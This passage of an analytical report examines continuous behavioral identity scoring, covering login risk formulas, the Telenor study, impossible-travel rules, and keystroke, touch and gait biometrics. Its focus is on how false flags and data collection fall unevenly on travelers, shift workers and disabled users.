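# Fairness and surveillance costs of continuous behavioral identity scoring

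## How continuous identity scoring works and how it goes wrong

Continuous identity scoring systems repeatedly and automatically estimate, during or across sessions, whether the person using an account is who they claim to be. They compare how, where and when that person acts with a baseline, a stored record of the account holder's usual behavior, devices, places and times. Security engineers also call this continuous authentication or session monitoring. Unlike a password prompt or a fingerprint reader, such a system requires no action from the user as long as the scores look normal, so the user may not know it is running.

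Continuous identity scoring is meant to catch impostors who have already got past the login. Some are synthetic impostors, who use AI tools such as a generated face, a cloned voice or a software agent to operate a false or stolen identity. Systems also wrongly flag some genuine users as impostors, and may do so more often for people with irregular lives or with bodies that work differently from most. Because a system needs a record of normal behavior to detect departures from it, its operator has to collect data about every user to find a few impostors.

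### Why one check at login is not enough

After a user logs in, a website typically gives the browser a session secret, usually in a cookie, and accepts it in place of the password until the session ends. A thief who copies the secret can often carry on as the user. Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Identity Guidelines*, warn that hijacking a session after login can do damage similar to that from a stolen login. Their document, NIST SP 800-63B-4, is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guideline for logging in to government systems, and private organizations may also adopt it. The guideline also describes newer protocols that lower the risk from theft without using behavioral data, by making the browser prove cryptographically that it holds the secret.

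Better session secrets don't stop an impostor who logs in with valid credentials. The FBI's *Account Takeover Fraud via Impersonation of Financial Institution Support* (2025) describes criminals who pose as bank staff to get into customers' accounts. A customer who believes the caller may hand over every code needed to log in.

Generated faces and voices can let the deception start earlier, when someone opens an account or applies for a job. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarizes complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes online job interviews in which the applicant's lip movements and coughs do not match the sound. The goal is generally access to the employer's network, which an applicant who is hired gets with a genuine password.

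Software agents raise a different problem. A service issues an access token to let an application act for a user, and the token can stay valid long after the user has left. Temoshok and colleagues therefore forbid services from treating a token alone as evidence that the user is present. An AI agent that pays its owner's bills may use such a token, and so may an agent controlled by a thief. Behavioral scoring might distinguish the two, but only if the baseline describes the agent. If the baseline describes the owner's typing and waking hours instead, the legitimate agent also looks like an impostor.

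Impersonation is common. Cifas, the British fraud prevention service, counted nearly 130,000 cases of identity fraud in the first half of 2026, 9% more than a year earlier, and about 40,000 account takeovers (*Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud*, 2026). These figures cover every method, and Cifas does not count AI cases separately. Muncaster's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (2026) reports that filings in the narrower category of "false identity" fell by 35%, while Cifas's intelligence pointed to growing concern about synthetic identities. Filings may have fallen because there were fewer false identities or because they were harder to detect.

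Of about a million complaints to the FBI center in 2025, 22,364 mentioned AI, and only 460 of those were about identity theft. Investment scams accounted for about 70% of the AI-related losses. The true number of AI impersonations is probably higher, since victims often cannot tell whether AI was involved, but nobody has published a good count.

### From signals to a decision

A scoring system begins by collecting signals. Section 5.3 of the NIST guideline lists the kinds that a service may evaluate during a session:

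- usage patterns, velocity (how quickly events follow one another) and timing
- behavioral biometrics, meaning the recognition of a person by how they act, for example by typing cadence
- characteristics of the device and browser, such as the languages the browser accepts
- geolocation
- characteristics of the IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, such as membership in a block known for abuse

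Each of these can change for innocent reasons. People travel, buy a new phone, hurt a wrist or start working nights.

*Continuous Behavioral Authentication via Multi-Expert BERT Log Analysis for Secure Data Sharing* (2026) reviews earlier experiments with other signals, in which phones identified their owners by touch, movement and power consumption. In another experiment it cites, the Wi-Fi networks a phone connected to identified its user up to 93% of the time, and such patterns stayed stable over 19 months.

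The system builds the baseline from the signals. This takes time, and a new user has no history to compare with. The baseline records the behavior of whoever was using the account while the system was learning, so a score measures only whether today's user resembles last month's. If an impostor opened the account or sat through the job interview, the impostor's habits become the baseline, and the impostor will score well.

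People's habits also drift, so the operator has to decide how fast the baseline should adapt. If it adapts slowly, the system will keep flagging someone whose life has changed, but if it adapts quickly, a patient intruder can gradually shift it to match their own behavior.

The system next calculates a score for how badly the current activity fits the baseline. It may use a simple rule, such as adding points for an unfamiliar country, or a machine-learning model trained on many users. Login systems, for instance, may weigh how unusual a feature is for this account against how common it is among all accounts. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system flags the session as suspicious, whether or not the suspicion is right. Otherwise, the session continues.

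The response to a flag matters as much to the user as the score does. The mildest response is a step-up check, which requires extra proof of identity such as a code or a fingerprint. The operator can also block the session or refer the case to a person. Temoshok and colleagues recommend that a service which detects potential fraud reauthenticate the user, end the session or notify support staff. A step-up check takes most users a few seconds, but they need to have the right phone at hand and be able to use it. Referral to a person may correct a mistake or leave the user locked out until somebody reviews the case.

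The NIST guideline states that a service "MAY" monitor sessions, and NIST's *Privacy Considerations* describes the monitoring as optional. If an organization does monitor sessions, its privacy risk assessment must cover collecting the signals, storing users' expected characteristics and processing both. In that assessment, the organization estimates how likely its record-keeping is to cause users a problem, such as a loss of trust, and how serious the problem would be. Section 5.3 sets no limit on mistaken flags and does not call for comparing error rates between groups of users.

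### Error rates and base rates

A scoring system can make two kinds of errors. The false rejection rate is the share of genuine users' attempts that the system treats as an impostor's, and the false acceptance rate is the share of impostors' attempts that it treats as genuine. The operator sets a threshold for how unusual behavior must be before the system flags it. Raising that threshold means fewer genuine users are flagged, but more impostors are accepted.

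Researchers often summarize a system by its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false rejections and false acceptances are equally frequent. The phone experiment with touch, movement and power consumption, which had 59 users, reached 6.1% to 6.9%. A newer system in *Deep Learning Based Behavioral Drift Modeling for Continuous Biometric Authentication* (2026) reached 3.77% when people typed a fixed text and 10.05% when they typed freely. The equal error rate is useful for comparing systems, but an operator can run a system at a different threshold and, for arithmetic reasons, usually has to.

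The arithmetic depends on the base rate, which is the share of all sessions or people that are impostors. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 sessions, 100 of them by impostors. Its system catches 90% of the impostors and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine sessions.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impostors' sessions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Genuine sessions | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
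| All sessions | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flags are right, which is about one in 112, or 0.9%. The system still classifies 99% of sessions correctly, but accuracy is a poor measure here because a system that never flagged anyone would be 99.99% accurate. For half of the flags to be right, the false rejection rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or roughly one genuine session in 11,000. At the phone experiment's rate of 6.1%, the same million sessions would produce about 61,000 false flags.

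The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the base rate. If impostors were behind 1% of the sessions instead of 0.01%, the same system would produce 9,000 true flags and 9,900 false ones, so nearly half the flags would be correct. A company under heavy attack may face that rate, but an ordinary bank or employer probably doesn't on a typical day. An operator who assumes that most flags are right will treat many honest people as impostors.

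Laboratory tests tend to hide this, because researchers often test on roughly equal numbers of genuine and impostor samples. With 1,000 of each, the system in the example would raise 900 true flags and 10 false ones, so 99% of its flags would be right. *Deep Learning Based Behavioral Drift Modeling for Continuous Biometric Authentication* reports an F1 score of 30.18% on an unbalanced test set and 88.61% on a balanced one. F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive calls that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. The paper sensibly recommends choosing the threshold on balanced data and then projecting the number of errors from the proportions of genuine and impostor samples in the real deployment, which is the step that protects users.

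The term "false positive" also varies in meaning across this literature. In the drift paper, it means an impostor whom the system accepted, because a "positive" there is a successful match. In fraud detection, it usually means a genuine customer whom the system flagged as suspicious. A low false positive rate can therefore mean few wrongful flags in one paper, while in another it doesn't measure wrongful flags at all.

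### What repetition does

A login check happens once, but a continuous system may repeat its check every few minutes, and each check can wrongly flag a genuine user. If the false rejection rate is 1% and the checks are independent, a genuine user who is checked 20 times a day has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of at least one false flag that day, and a 63% chance over five working days. At a false rejection rate of 3%, the daily chance is 46%.

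Treating errors as independent is a simplification, since they often recur for the same people. For a given average rate, fewer users are then ever falsely flagged, but those who are get flagged many times. In the extreme case, a 1% rate could mean that one user in 100 fails every check and the rest never fail any. A test report would show the same average as if the errors were spread evenly across users.

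Operators can reduce the effect by combining evidence over several checks before they act, but this gives an intruder more time. They can also combine different tests. Assuming the tests are independent, the drift paper multiplies its two error rates, 3.77% and 10.05%, to get a theoretical chance of about 0.38% that an attacker passes both. But genuine users must also pass both tests, and under the same assumption, about 13% of genuine attempts would fail at least one at those thresholds. Raising a flag only when both tests fail would flag fewer genuine users but admit more attackers.

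### Fairness and surveillance

An average error rate doesn't show how errors are spread across people. The most familiar fairness question is which people face more frequent errors. A system might falsely reject 1% of attempts overall but 3% of attempts by people who have a tremor or who work in a different place every day. The risk also depends on how often each person is checked. Someone with a 1% rate and five checks a day has a 5% daily chance of a false flag, while someone with a 3% rate and 20 checks has a 46% chance, more than nine times as high.

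Even if a system has equal error rates across groups, most of the harm could still fall on one group, because the same error can hurt some people more than others. A false flag may take an office worker a minute to clear with an authentication app. Someone who has no second device, or whose pay stops while the account is blocked, may lose a day's income. NIST notes in its guidance on digital identity risk that failures in identity processes can affect user groups to different degrees. Better models and broader training data address how often errors happen, while a quick appeal or a second way to prove identity reduces the harm of each one.

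The surveillance burdens also come in two parts, starting with what the system collects. In the worked example, the operator monitors 999,900 genuine sessions to look for 100 false ones, so genuine users are monitored even if they are never flagged. The data can also reveal more than identity. *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident* (2026) examines 11 authentication models on nine datasets of eye gaze, voice, typing, touch and gait. It raises the concern that the compact numerical profiles these models use to recognize people may also encode demographic attributes irrelevant to logging in. Processing on the user's own device can reduce the exposure, but some signals, such as location history, are sensitive in themselves.

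Continuous identity scoring also creates a risk of function creep, in which data collected for one purpose is later used for another. A record of when somebody types, kept to detect intruders, also shows when that person works, which a manager or an investigator may find useful. Temoshok and colleagues warn that processing personal attributes for purposes other than those specified at collection can create privacy risks. Where an organization relies on consent for such extra uses, the guideline does not let it make that consent a condition of logging in. But the guideline does not require consent for every new use, and it includes related fraud mitigation among the original purposes, which is a broad category for an employer or a benefits agency.

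Making a scoring system fairer can require more surveillance. Using more signals may reduce false flags, but it will increase data collection. To check whether a system rejects disabled users more often, the operator has to know which users are disabled, and many of them would rather not disclose that.

Operators rarely publish their error rates, so it is mostly unknown how often deployed systems make these mistakes. Some secrecy is reasonable because attackers could use details of thresholds and signals, but an overall false rejection rate would reveal little. Research papers fill only part of the gap. *A Systematic Review of Context- and Behavior-Aware Adaptive Authentication in Mobile Environments* (2025) found that 38.1% of the studies it reviewed reported false positives (genuine users whom the system wrongly doubted) and 23.8% addressed ethical practices such as demographic fairness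 or audits after deployment. These figures cover academic studies, and commercial practice could be better or worse.

The usable evidence therefore comes from different kinds of cases: login records, laboratory tests of typing and gait, bank fraud rules, court judgments, and disputes over work, care and state benefits. Several concern human fraudsters, or systems that follow simple rules without machine learning. Their false rejection rates do not apply to a system built to detect AI impostors. But a wrong flag in such a system can lead to a blocked account or a stopped payment in the same way, and the same legal limits can apply to the data behind it.

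## Login risk scores and unusual locations: the Telenor study

In risk-based authentication, a service compares the location, network and browser of each login with the account's earlier logins, and asks for extra proof of identity only if the login looks unusual. This is a limited form of continuous identity scoring because the service checks the user at each login but not during the session. Cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Britain and Australia recommend it, partly because few people turn on two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof at every login. In 2021, only about 4% of Facebook users had turned it on.

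Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues (2022), in *Pump Up Password Security!*, ran the first long-term test of login risk scoring at a large service, using records of 3.3 million users and 31.3 million login attempts at the Norwegian telecommunications company Telenor. The attackers in the study held stolen passwords, and nothing suggests that they used AI. The scoring formula is still relevant to AI impostors, because it penalizes travelers and occasional users regardless of the kind of attacker the operator wants to stop.

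### How the study worked

Telenor's customers used the service to reach their bills, cloud storage and other accounts. Between February 2020 and February 2021 it recorded 12.5 million successful logins and 18.8 million failed ones. The company's security team identified 87 of the successful logins as account takeovers. Users logged in an average of 3.8 times during the year, with a median of two.

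The researchers replayed the logins on a computing cluster in their original order, so the study did not interrupt any of these people. For each login, they restored the login history as it stood at that moment, calculated a risk score, and noted whether a given threshold would have triggered a request for more proof of identity. The score used the IP address, the country and network operator derived from it, and the user agent string, a line of text that gives the browser, operating system and type of device.

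To choose thresholds, the researchers modeled four attackers, all of whom already have the right password:

- The naive attacker logs in from a random address anywhere in the world.
- The VPN attacker knows the victim's country and uses an address there, for instance through a virtual private network (VPN), which sends traffic out through a server elsewhere.
- The targeted attacker also picks a location, device and browser that the victim would be likely to use.
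- The very targeted attacker has gathered everything available about one victim. Here the researchers replayed the 87 real takeovers.

They simulated the other three with IP addresses that appeared both in Telenor's failed logins and on a public list of addresses used in attacks. About 97% of the attacks they identified came from a different country than the victim's, which explains why location is an attractive signal.

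### The score, term by term

The formula comes from LinkedIn. Freeman, Jain and colleagues (2016), in *Who Are You?*, started from a standard statistical test, the likelihood ratio. It divides the probability of seeing this login if an attacker is making it by the probability of seeing it if the real user is. In the version that Wiefling and colleagues mostly used, the score is:

score = [p(value₁) / p(value₁ given this user)] × [p(value₂) / p(value₂ given this user)] × … × [p(user given attack) / p(user given legitimate)]

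Every fraction except the last concerns one feature, such as the country. The numerator is the share of all users' logins that had the same value, and the denominator is the share of this user's past logins that had it. Operators seldom have enough examples of attacks to know what attackers look like, so the numerator models an attacker as a random member of the whole user population.

Suppose 90% of logins to a service come from Norway and 2% from Spain. One user is nearly always in Norway, and another spends half the year in each country.

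| Login | Share of all logins | Share of this user's logins | Country term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled user, at home in Norway | 90% | 99% | 0.91 |
| Settled user, on a trip to Spain | 2% | 0.1% | 20 |
| User with two homes, in Spain | 2% | 50% | 0.04 |
| User with two homes, in Norway | 90% | 50% | 1.8 |

The trip multiplies the settled user's score by 22. The user with two homes gets a very low score in Spain, because few other people log in from there, but scores about twice as high in Norway as the settled user. Spreading logins over more places raises the score in Norway further. Someone who divides them evenly among ten countries would have a country term of 9 there, without having done anything unusual.

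The 0.1% in the table is an artificial value. If the settled user has never been to Spain, the true share of their logins from there is zero, and the formula would divide by zero. Freeman and colleagues therefore use smoothing, which takes a little probability away from the values the system has seen and reserves it for values it hasn't. If a user has logged in from nine different addresses and the system allows for three unseen ones, each of the twelve gets a probability of 1/12. An unseen address on a familiar network gets a higher probability than one from a new country.

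How much the score penalizes travel depends on how much probability the designer reserves for unseen locations. With LinkedIn's first setting, a login from a completely new country could be only about twice as suspicious as one from the most common network in the most common country. The engineers changed the setting partly because their experience suggested the gap should be much larger, and partly because an algorithm failed to converge. The larger gap may well be good for security, but choosing it was partly a matter of judgment, and it puts a burden on travelers.

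Another odd result is that a trip to a rare destination may hardly raise the score. If only 0.1% of all logins came from Iceland, and the settled user's smoothed probability there was also 0.1%, the country term would be 1. The formula treats attackers as a random sample of customers, who would rarely log in from Iceland. Real attackers are not such a sample, so an operator has a reason to add data about where attacks come from, but doing so creates another problem.

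The factor of 20 would not have appeared unchanged in Telenor's scores, because the researchers gave the full IP address a weight of 0.6, the network 0.3 and the country only 0.1. But a trip usually changes all three, and a traveler who borrows a computer changes the browser as well. The formula multiplies the terms for location and browser as if they were independent, although Freeman and colleagues acknowledge that in practice they are not.

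The last fraction depends on how often the user logs in, not on the login being scored. Without data on who gets attacked, Wiefling and colleagues assumed that every user was equally likely to be a target, so the numerator is one divided by the number of users. The denominator is this user's share of all legitimate logins. The fraction therefore equals the average number of logins per user divided by this user's number. It is 10 for someone who logs in a tenth as often as average and 0.1 for someone who logs in ten times as often. Multiplying by the country terms above gives the occasional user a score of 9.1 at home in Norway and the frequent user a score of 2 on a first trip to Spain.

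### How often genuine users had to prove themselves

The results depend on how many attackers the operator wants to stop. This table gives the median number of logins per request for extra proof of identity, for users with 12 past logins.

| Attackers blocked | Naive | VPN | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 99.5% | 4 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 99% | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 98% | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 90% | no requests | 12 | 12 |

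Few Telenor customers had that much history. After four logins, close to the average, the median user would have needed to give extra proof at every second login for the system to block 99% of targeted attackers. Wiefling and colleagues conclude that risk-based authentication "rarely requests re-authentication in practice". That is fair compared with two-factor authentication, which requires extra proof every time, but one login in four or one in two is not rare by ordinary standards. Nearly all of these requests would have gone to genuine users, since the company knew of only one takeover per 144,000 successful logins.

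The very targeted attackers were much harder to stop. To catch 78% of them, the system had to ask the median user with 12 logins for proof at every sixth login, and to catch 90%, it had to ask at every login. These figures are rough because they come from 87 cases that Telenor identified, but these attackers are the closest in the study to an AI impostor that copies its victim's habits. Freeman and colleagues note that a user agent string is very easy to fake and that an address in the right network is only moderately harder to get.

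Medians can hide a minority whom the system stops constantly, and people who move around a lot would be in it. The results are probably also better than they would have been in a normal year, because pandemic restrictions kept many Norwegians at home and fewer customers logged in from abroad.

With a threshold that blocked 99% of VPN and targeted attackers, the typical daily user had to give extra proof at every fourth login, while people who logged in weekly or less often had to do so almost every time. Wiefling and colleagues attribute this to browser updates and new IP addresses, which are more likely after a long gap between logins. The last term of the formula probably adds to the effect, because it raises an occasional user's score even if nothing has changed.

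They argue that the burden on these users is small, since answering one request a month takes little time. I put more weight on their other observation, that someone surprised by a request after several months may be unable to answer it.

The largest group of Telenor's users, 48%, logged in less than once a month. To give them an experience like that of daily users, the operator would have to lower the share of targeted attackers it blocks from 99.5% to 97%, which would let through six times as many.

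### Newer studies, login hours and shift work

Sasikumar and Nagarajan (2026), in *A hybrid machine learning and explainable AI framework for optimizing risk-based authentication*, trained newer models on a synthetic copy of the Telenor data that the original team had released for research. In their largest test, of 6 million login attempts, the tuned system requested extra proof in 4.7% of cases and denied 0.2%. Its accuracy was 96.5%, but approving every login would have been more accurate if takeovers were as rare in the test data as in Telenor's own. The original researchers collected no demographic data, for privacy reasons, so neither study can show whether migrants, disabled people or shift workers face more checks.

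Sasikumar and Nagarajan also added the hour and day of the login to the features. *What's in Score for Website Users* (Wiefling, Dürmuth and Lo Iacono, 2021), an earlier study of 780 users, had listed the hour among the few useful features that are hard to fake. The Telenor scores left the hour out, and none of these studies measured its effect on people who work rotating shifts. The following is therefore an inference from the formula, with invented numbers.

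Suppose 1% of all logins fall between 3 and 4 a.m. A nurse who has worked only days might have a smoothed probability of 0.1% for that hour, which gives a term of 10 on her first night shift. A colleague who always works nights and makes 10% of her logins in that hour gets a term of 0.1. After months of rotation, the first nurse might reach 3% and a term of 0.33, but only if the system still counts her earlier night shifts. If it gives old logins less weight, as Freeman and colleagues suggest it might, each return to nights could bring a new round of requests. Her daytime logins would also score slightly worse than a regular day worker's, since they make up a smaller share of her history.

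Simpler systems add points instead of multiplying probabilities. *Trackly* (2026) adds 0.1 for an unusual login hour, 0.2 for an unfamiliar country and 0.3 for a new device or browser. An unusual hour alone adds little, but a worker sent to a different site for a night shift may collect several penalties at once. *AdaptAuth* (2025) treats unusual shifts of time zone as suspicious and assumes that a real user normally has one or two internet providers. People who depend on libraries, cafés and friends for internet access don't fit that assumption. The design in *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) relies on human experts to match unusual logins to the attacks they resemble.

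### Impossible travel

The simplest location rule flags any login from a country that is new to the account. When Freeman and colleagues tried it on LinkedIn's data, it stopped 99% of one large automated attack but only 6.7% of takeovers by other attackers. It also flagged 3.7% of legitimate logins. LinkedIn already used country history in its defenses, so the data probably underrepresented attackers whom the rule would catch.

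An impossible-travel rule instead flags two successive logins if nobody could have traveled between their estimated locations in the time between them. *Trackly* sets the speed limit at 1,000 km/h, slightly faster than a passenger jet, and adds 0.4 points, its heaviest penalty, when a pair of logins exceeds it. This is fairer to ordinary travelers than the country rule, since someone who flies to Madrid and logs in that evening isn't flagged.

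The system measures the apparent location of a connection, which can differ from the person's location. Someone in Oslo who logs in at 9:00 and again at 9:10 through an employer's VPN server in Frankfurt, about 1,100 km away, seems to have traveled at 6,600 km/h. Mobile operators can cause the same error by routing a phone's traffic through a distant city. Shared accounts cause a different error. If a couple share an account and one of them is abroad, both locations are real and the logins did come from different people, but nobody has stolen the account.

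*Cry Wolf* (2020) built a set of practice alerts for security analysts from situations at the University of North Carolina Wilmington. Besides 19 true alarms, the set includes 7 false alarms from VPNs, 8 from mobile devices, 12 from servers and hosting services, and 21 from trips with roughly normal travel times. *Cry Wolf* designed the set for experiments, so the numbers don't show how common each kind of false alarm is. *Trackly* suggests exempting known company VPNs, which helps office workers but not people who use a private VPN for safety or to get around censorship.

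Large services react very differently to location changes. Makowski and Pöhn (2023), in *Evaluation of Real-World Risk-Based Authentication at Online Services Revisited*, created test accounts at Google, Amazon and Facebook and logged in through VPNs, sometimes leaving enough time for a real journey and sometimes not. Google asked most of its test accounts for extra proof even when the journey was possible. Amazon at most asked the user to re-enter the password and solve a puzzle to show they were human. Facebook suspended two of the six accounts after a few attempts. Uploading a photo lifted the suspension, but further logins triggered it again. The test identities were fake, so Facebook may have had other grounds for suspicion, but a genuine traveler could face the same sequence.

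Users may also distrust the warning. *Who is Trying to Access My Account?* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 258 people about notices of login attempts they had not made. Among respondents, 46% suspected that such a notice might be phishing, and 36% were unsure how to respond.

Some recent proposals aim for a milder response. *Towards a Risk-Cost Model for Financial Adaptive Authentication* (2026) proposes weighing user friction and privacy exposure along with expected fraud losses when deciding whether to accept, challenge or reject a login. This is sensible, although a single average value for friction would understate the harm to someone who cannot receive a verification code. *Adaptive Authorization as a Second Line of Defense* (2026) proposes restricting what a user may do when some risk remains after login. A traveler might then read a bill but not change the payment details,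 which is usually better than a locked account.

### When attacks count against a country

Freeman's full formula has another factor for each feature, the probability of an attack given that feature's value. For an IP address, this might reflect earlier abuse from the same address. If the operator includes the country, everyone who connects from a country with many attacks gets a higher score. Suppose one country accounts for 20% of recorded attacks and another for 0.2%. With everything else equal, a login from the first would score 100 times as high. At Telenor, most of the identified attacks came from one distant country, so this factor would have raised the score most for a customer visiting family there.

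Wiefling and colleagues tested attack data in two ways. Adding the number of failed logins on each account made it easier to distinguish genuine users from very targeted attackers, but harder to distinguish them from other attackers. Adding the features of failed logins as well led to more re-authentication requests for genuine users under all four attacker models. Attackers often choose popular browsers, so the system penalized the many honest people who use them. They advise operators to use attack data "only with caution or not at all" because it performed poorly. They did not test whether the data disadvantaged people from particular countries.

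LinkedIn's results suggest the opposite. At a false rejection rate of 10%, Freeman and colleagues' system caught 77% of compromised accounts when it used the company's own reputation scores for addresses and browsers, and 60% when it didn't. Data quality may explain why the two studies disagree, since Telenor's failed logins presumably included many customers who had mistyped a password. Either way, an operator with good attack data has a security reason to use it, despite the advice from Telenor.

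Such penalties can fall on people who did nothing wrong. Many mobile and broadband providers put hundreds or thousands of customers behind one IP address because they don't have enough addresses. In *One IP address, many users*, Giotsas and Fayed of the internet company Cloudflare found that websites limited traffic from these shared addresses three times as often as from others, even though bots made up a smaller share of that traffic on average. Sharing is most common in Africa and parts of Asia. The study covered traffic limits, not login scores, but a login system that relies on the reputation of addresses could make the same error.

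### Can the operator collect less?

A database of past logins reveals where people have been and which devices they own. *Privacy Considerations for Risk-Based Authentication Systems* (Wiefling, Tolsdorf and Lo Iacono, 2021) warns about this exposure and proposes ways to reduce it, but finds that they help only in certain settings.

One option is to delete old logins. Wiefling and colleagues repeated the Telenor replay with one, three and six months of history instead of twelve, always keeping at least one login per user. Three months was enough against naive attackers. But when they set the system to block at least 99% of targeted attackers and kept less than six months, even daily users had to give extra proof at almost every login. They recommend six to twelve months for a service that wants strong protection. That is still a long record of people's movements. And if the operator kept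 only six months, someone who visits the same relatives every summer would appear to be logging in from a new place each year.

Another option is to replace the IP address with the round-trip time, the time a small message takes to travel from the server to the device and back. Distance adds delay, so an attacker abroad cannot easily fake a short round-trip time. In the Telenor data this worked almost as well. Targeted attackers scored on average 70 times as high as genuine users with the IP address and 68 times as high with the round-trip time rounded to 5 milliseconds. The test used only mobile devices, and the data were too sparse to include the very targeted attackers.

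The privacy gain is limited because the system still took the country and network from the IP address, and it would still flag the traveler in Spain. Delay is also evidence of a user's location, which an employer could use to check where staff are working. The researchers suggest that it might reveal how far a user is from their VPN server, which would weaken a tool people use to protect their privacy. Measuring delay also does not stop an attacker who controls a device near the victim.

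Stronger logins could remove much of the need for scoring. A passkey replaces the password with a secret cryptographic key, which the user's device or password manager holds and uses only on the genuine website. Criminals then have no password to guess, reuse or collect on a fake page, so the attackers in the Telenor study could not have started the way they did. A passkey also works the same way whether the user logs in from Norway or Spain.

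A passkey does not help if a thief can get into the account without it. Many services keep a password as a backup or let users recover an account by email. Wei and colleagues cite a 2018 study of 239 popular websites in which an attacker with only the victim's email password could have taken over accounts at 81% of them. A passkey also cannot stop someone who uses the victim's unlocked device, or an impostor who opened the account and registered the passkey.

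Passkeys protect the login but not the session cookie. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) attributes most session theft to malware that users download by mistake. To tie the session to the device, Google has Chrome create a pair of cryptographic keys and protect them in the computer's security chip (Rubery, *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows*). Websites can then check that the session is still on the same machine, and a copied cookie soon stops working elsewhere. In May, Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced that the feature was on by default for users of its Workspace office software in Chrome on Windows.

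Google promises only that binding a session to a device will reduce the risk of session theft. Binding doesn't stop malware that acts through the victim's own browser, or a criminal who persuades the victim to allow remote control, because both use the right device. If an impostor logs in with valid credentials, the system binds the session to the impostor's computer. An operator worried about these attacks will still want behavioral scores. Operators may also want them for account recovery, because when a customer loses the phone that held their passkey, the operator must decide whether an unfamiliar device in an unfamiliar place belongs to the right person.

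## Recognizing people by typing, touch and gait: who is rejected and what the data reveals

A traveler who borrows a laptop in Spain changes the location, network and browser that a login score relies on, but still types much as they do at home. Behavioral biometrics recognize people by how they type, swipe or walk. The software can collect these signals throughout a session from a keyboard or a phone's motion sensors. But because the signals come from the body, they can vary with physical differences, fatigue and injury.

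Most tests of these systems compare a person with other people who aren't trying to imitate anyone. *Deep Learning Based Behavioral Drift Modeling for Continuous Biometric Authentication*, for example, did not test impostors who use generative AI to copy a victim's rhythm. False acceptance rates from such tests are therefore a poor guide to how often AI impostors would be accepted. False rejection rates are less affected by this limitation, because whether a genuine user's typing passes a given threshold doesn't depend on who the attackers are.

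### From keystrokes to an embedding

A keyboard signals when each key is pressed and released. From these times, the software calculates how long each key was held and the gap between releasing one key and pressing the next. Suppose someone typing "th" presses T at 0 milliseconds and releases it at 90, then presses H at 130 and releases it at 210. The hold times are 90 and 80 milliseconds, and the gap is 40. Fast typists often press the next key before releasing the last one, which makes the gap negative.

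A neural network turns the keystroke times from a whole sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the typist. Engineers commonly train the network on three samples at once, two from one person and one from someone else, and adjust it so that the first two produce similar embeddings and the third produces a different one.

After training on thousands of people, the network can also handle people whose typing it has never processed. A new user types a few sentences, and the system stores their embeddings as the baseline. It then measures how far the embedding of the user's later typing is from that baseline. For example, if embeddings had only two numbers (real ones often have hundreds) and the baseline were (0.2, 0.7), a sample at (0.3, 0.6) would be 0.14 away and a sample at (0.9, 0.1) would be 0.92 away. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would accept the first sample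 and reject the second.

Touch and gait systems work the same way but use different measurements. A touch system may use the timing of swipes and the small movements of the phone in the hand, and a gait system uses the phone's acceleration and rotation as its owner walks.

Timing alone doesn't directly show what somebody writes, but many typing systems also record which keys are pressed. In *Keystroke Verification Challenge (KVC)*, Stragapede, Vera-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) tested two networks with and without this information. On desktop keyboards, removing it raised the better network's equal error rate from 6.8% to 9.0%. On phones, the better network's error rate was slightly lower without it (9.5% instead of 10.2%) once the researchers had added more timing measurements. An operator who records what people type on their phones should therefore have to explain why.

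### How well typing recognition works

The largest public test is the Keystroke Verification Challenge, an open competition with data from more than 185,000 people. *KVC-onGoing* (Stragapede, Vera-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Each volunteer read, memorized and typed 15 English sentences. Each sentence is one sample and averages about 48 characters. The system gets five sentences from one person as a baseline and has to decide whether other sentences came from that person.

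The winning system, from a laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires, had an equal error rate of 3.3% on desktop keyboards and 3.6% on phones. Letting in fewer impostors than that means rejecting many more genuine users:

| Impostors' sentences accepted | Genuine sentences rejected, desktop | Genuine sentences rejected, phone |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 12.0% | 17.4% |
| 0.1% | 44.2% | 63.6% |

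These results come from favorable conditions. Each volunteer typed all the sentences in one sitting on one device, so the test did not cover new keyboards, fatigue or changes over months. The volunteers had also chosen to take an online typing test, and most were native English speakers in the United States.

Everyday typing is harder to recognize than copied sentences. The drift paper trained four networks on free typing by 75 people and combined the networks' scores. At a threshold that accepts 5% of impostors' samples, the system rejects 16.5% of genuine ones. The paper also tested a system that checks how people type a fixed password, but it reports two false rejection rates for it, 3.1% and 11.7%, both at about 5% false acceptance. It doesn't explain the difference, so I would not rely on either.

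Accuracy is much lower when the test data comes from a later day than the training data. In a preliminary experiment on another dataset, accuracy was 95.0% when the training data included samples from both of a user's sessions, and 86.4% when the researchers trained on one session and tested on the other. A deployed system is always in the second situation because it can't train on future typing.

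The accuracy of touch recognition depends heavily on what the person is doing. *BioMoTouch* (2026) describes a phone system with an equal error rate of 0.4% when users were sitting and 1.5% when they were walking. Wet fingers raised the rate from 0.3% to 1.2%. These rates are low, but a cleaner or a nurse with damp hands could face about four times as many errors as an office worker. In a study of 470 users, *FETA* (Georgiev, Eberz and colleagues, 2022) found that equal error rates also varied widely by gesture, averaging 8.4% for left swipes, which were common in the study's app, and 19.0% for downward scrolls, which were rare.

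Gait results vary even more. On recordings of the same 53 people, one network in *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident* had an equal error rate of 0.6% and another had a rate of 24.3%. Reports of gait recognition accuracy need to include which system was tested and on which walkers.

### What one rejected word in six means over a day

Each sample in the free-typing test is only one word. According to *Fast Free-text Authentication via Instance-based Keystroke Dynamics* (Ayotte, Banavar and colleagues, 2020), earlier systems needed 500 or more characters of free text, about 100 English words, for reasonable performance.

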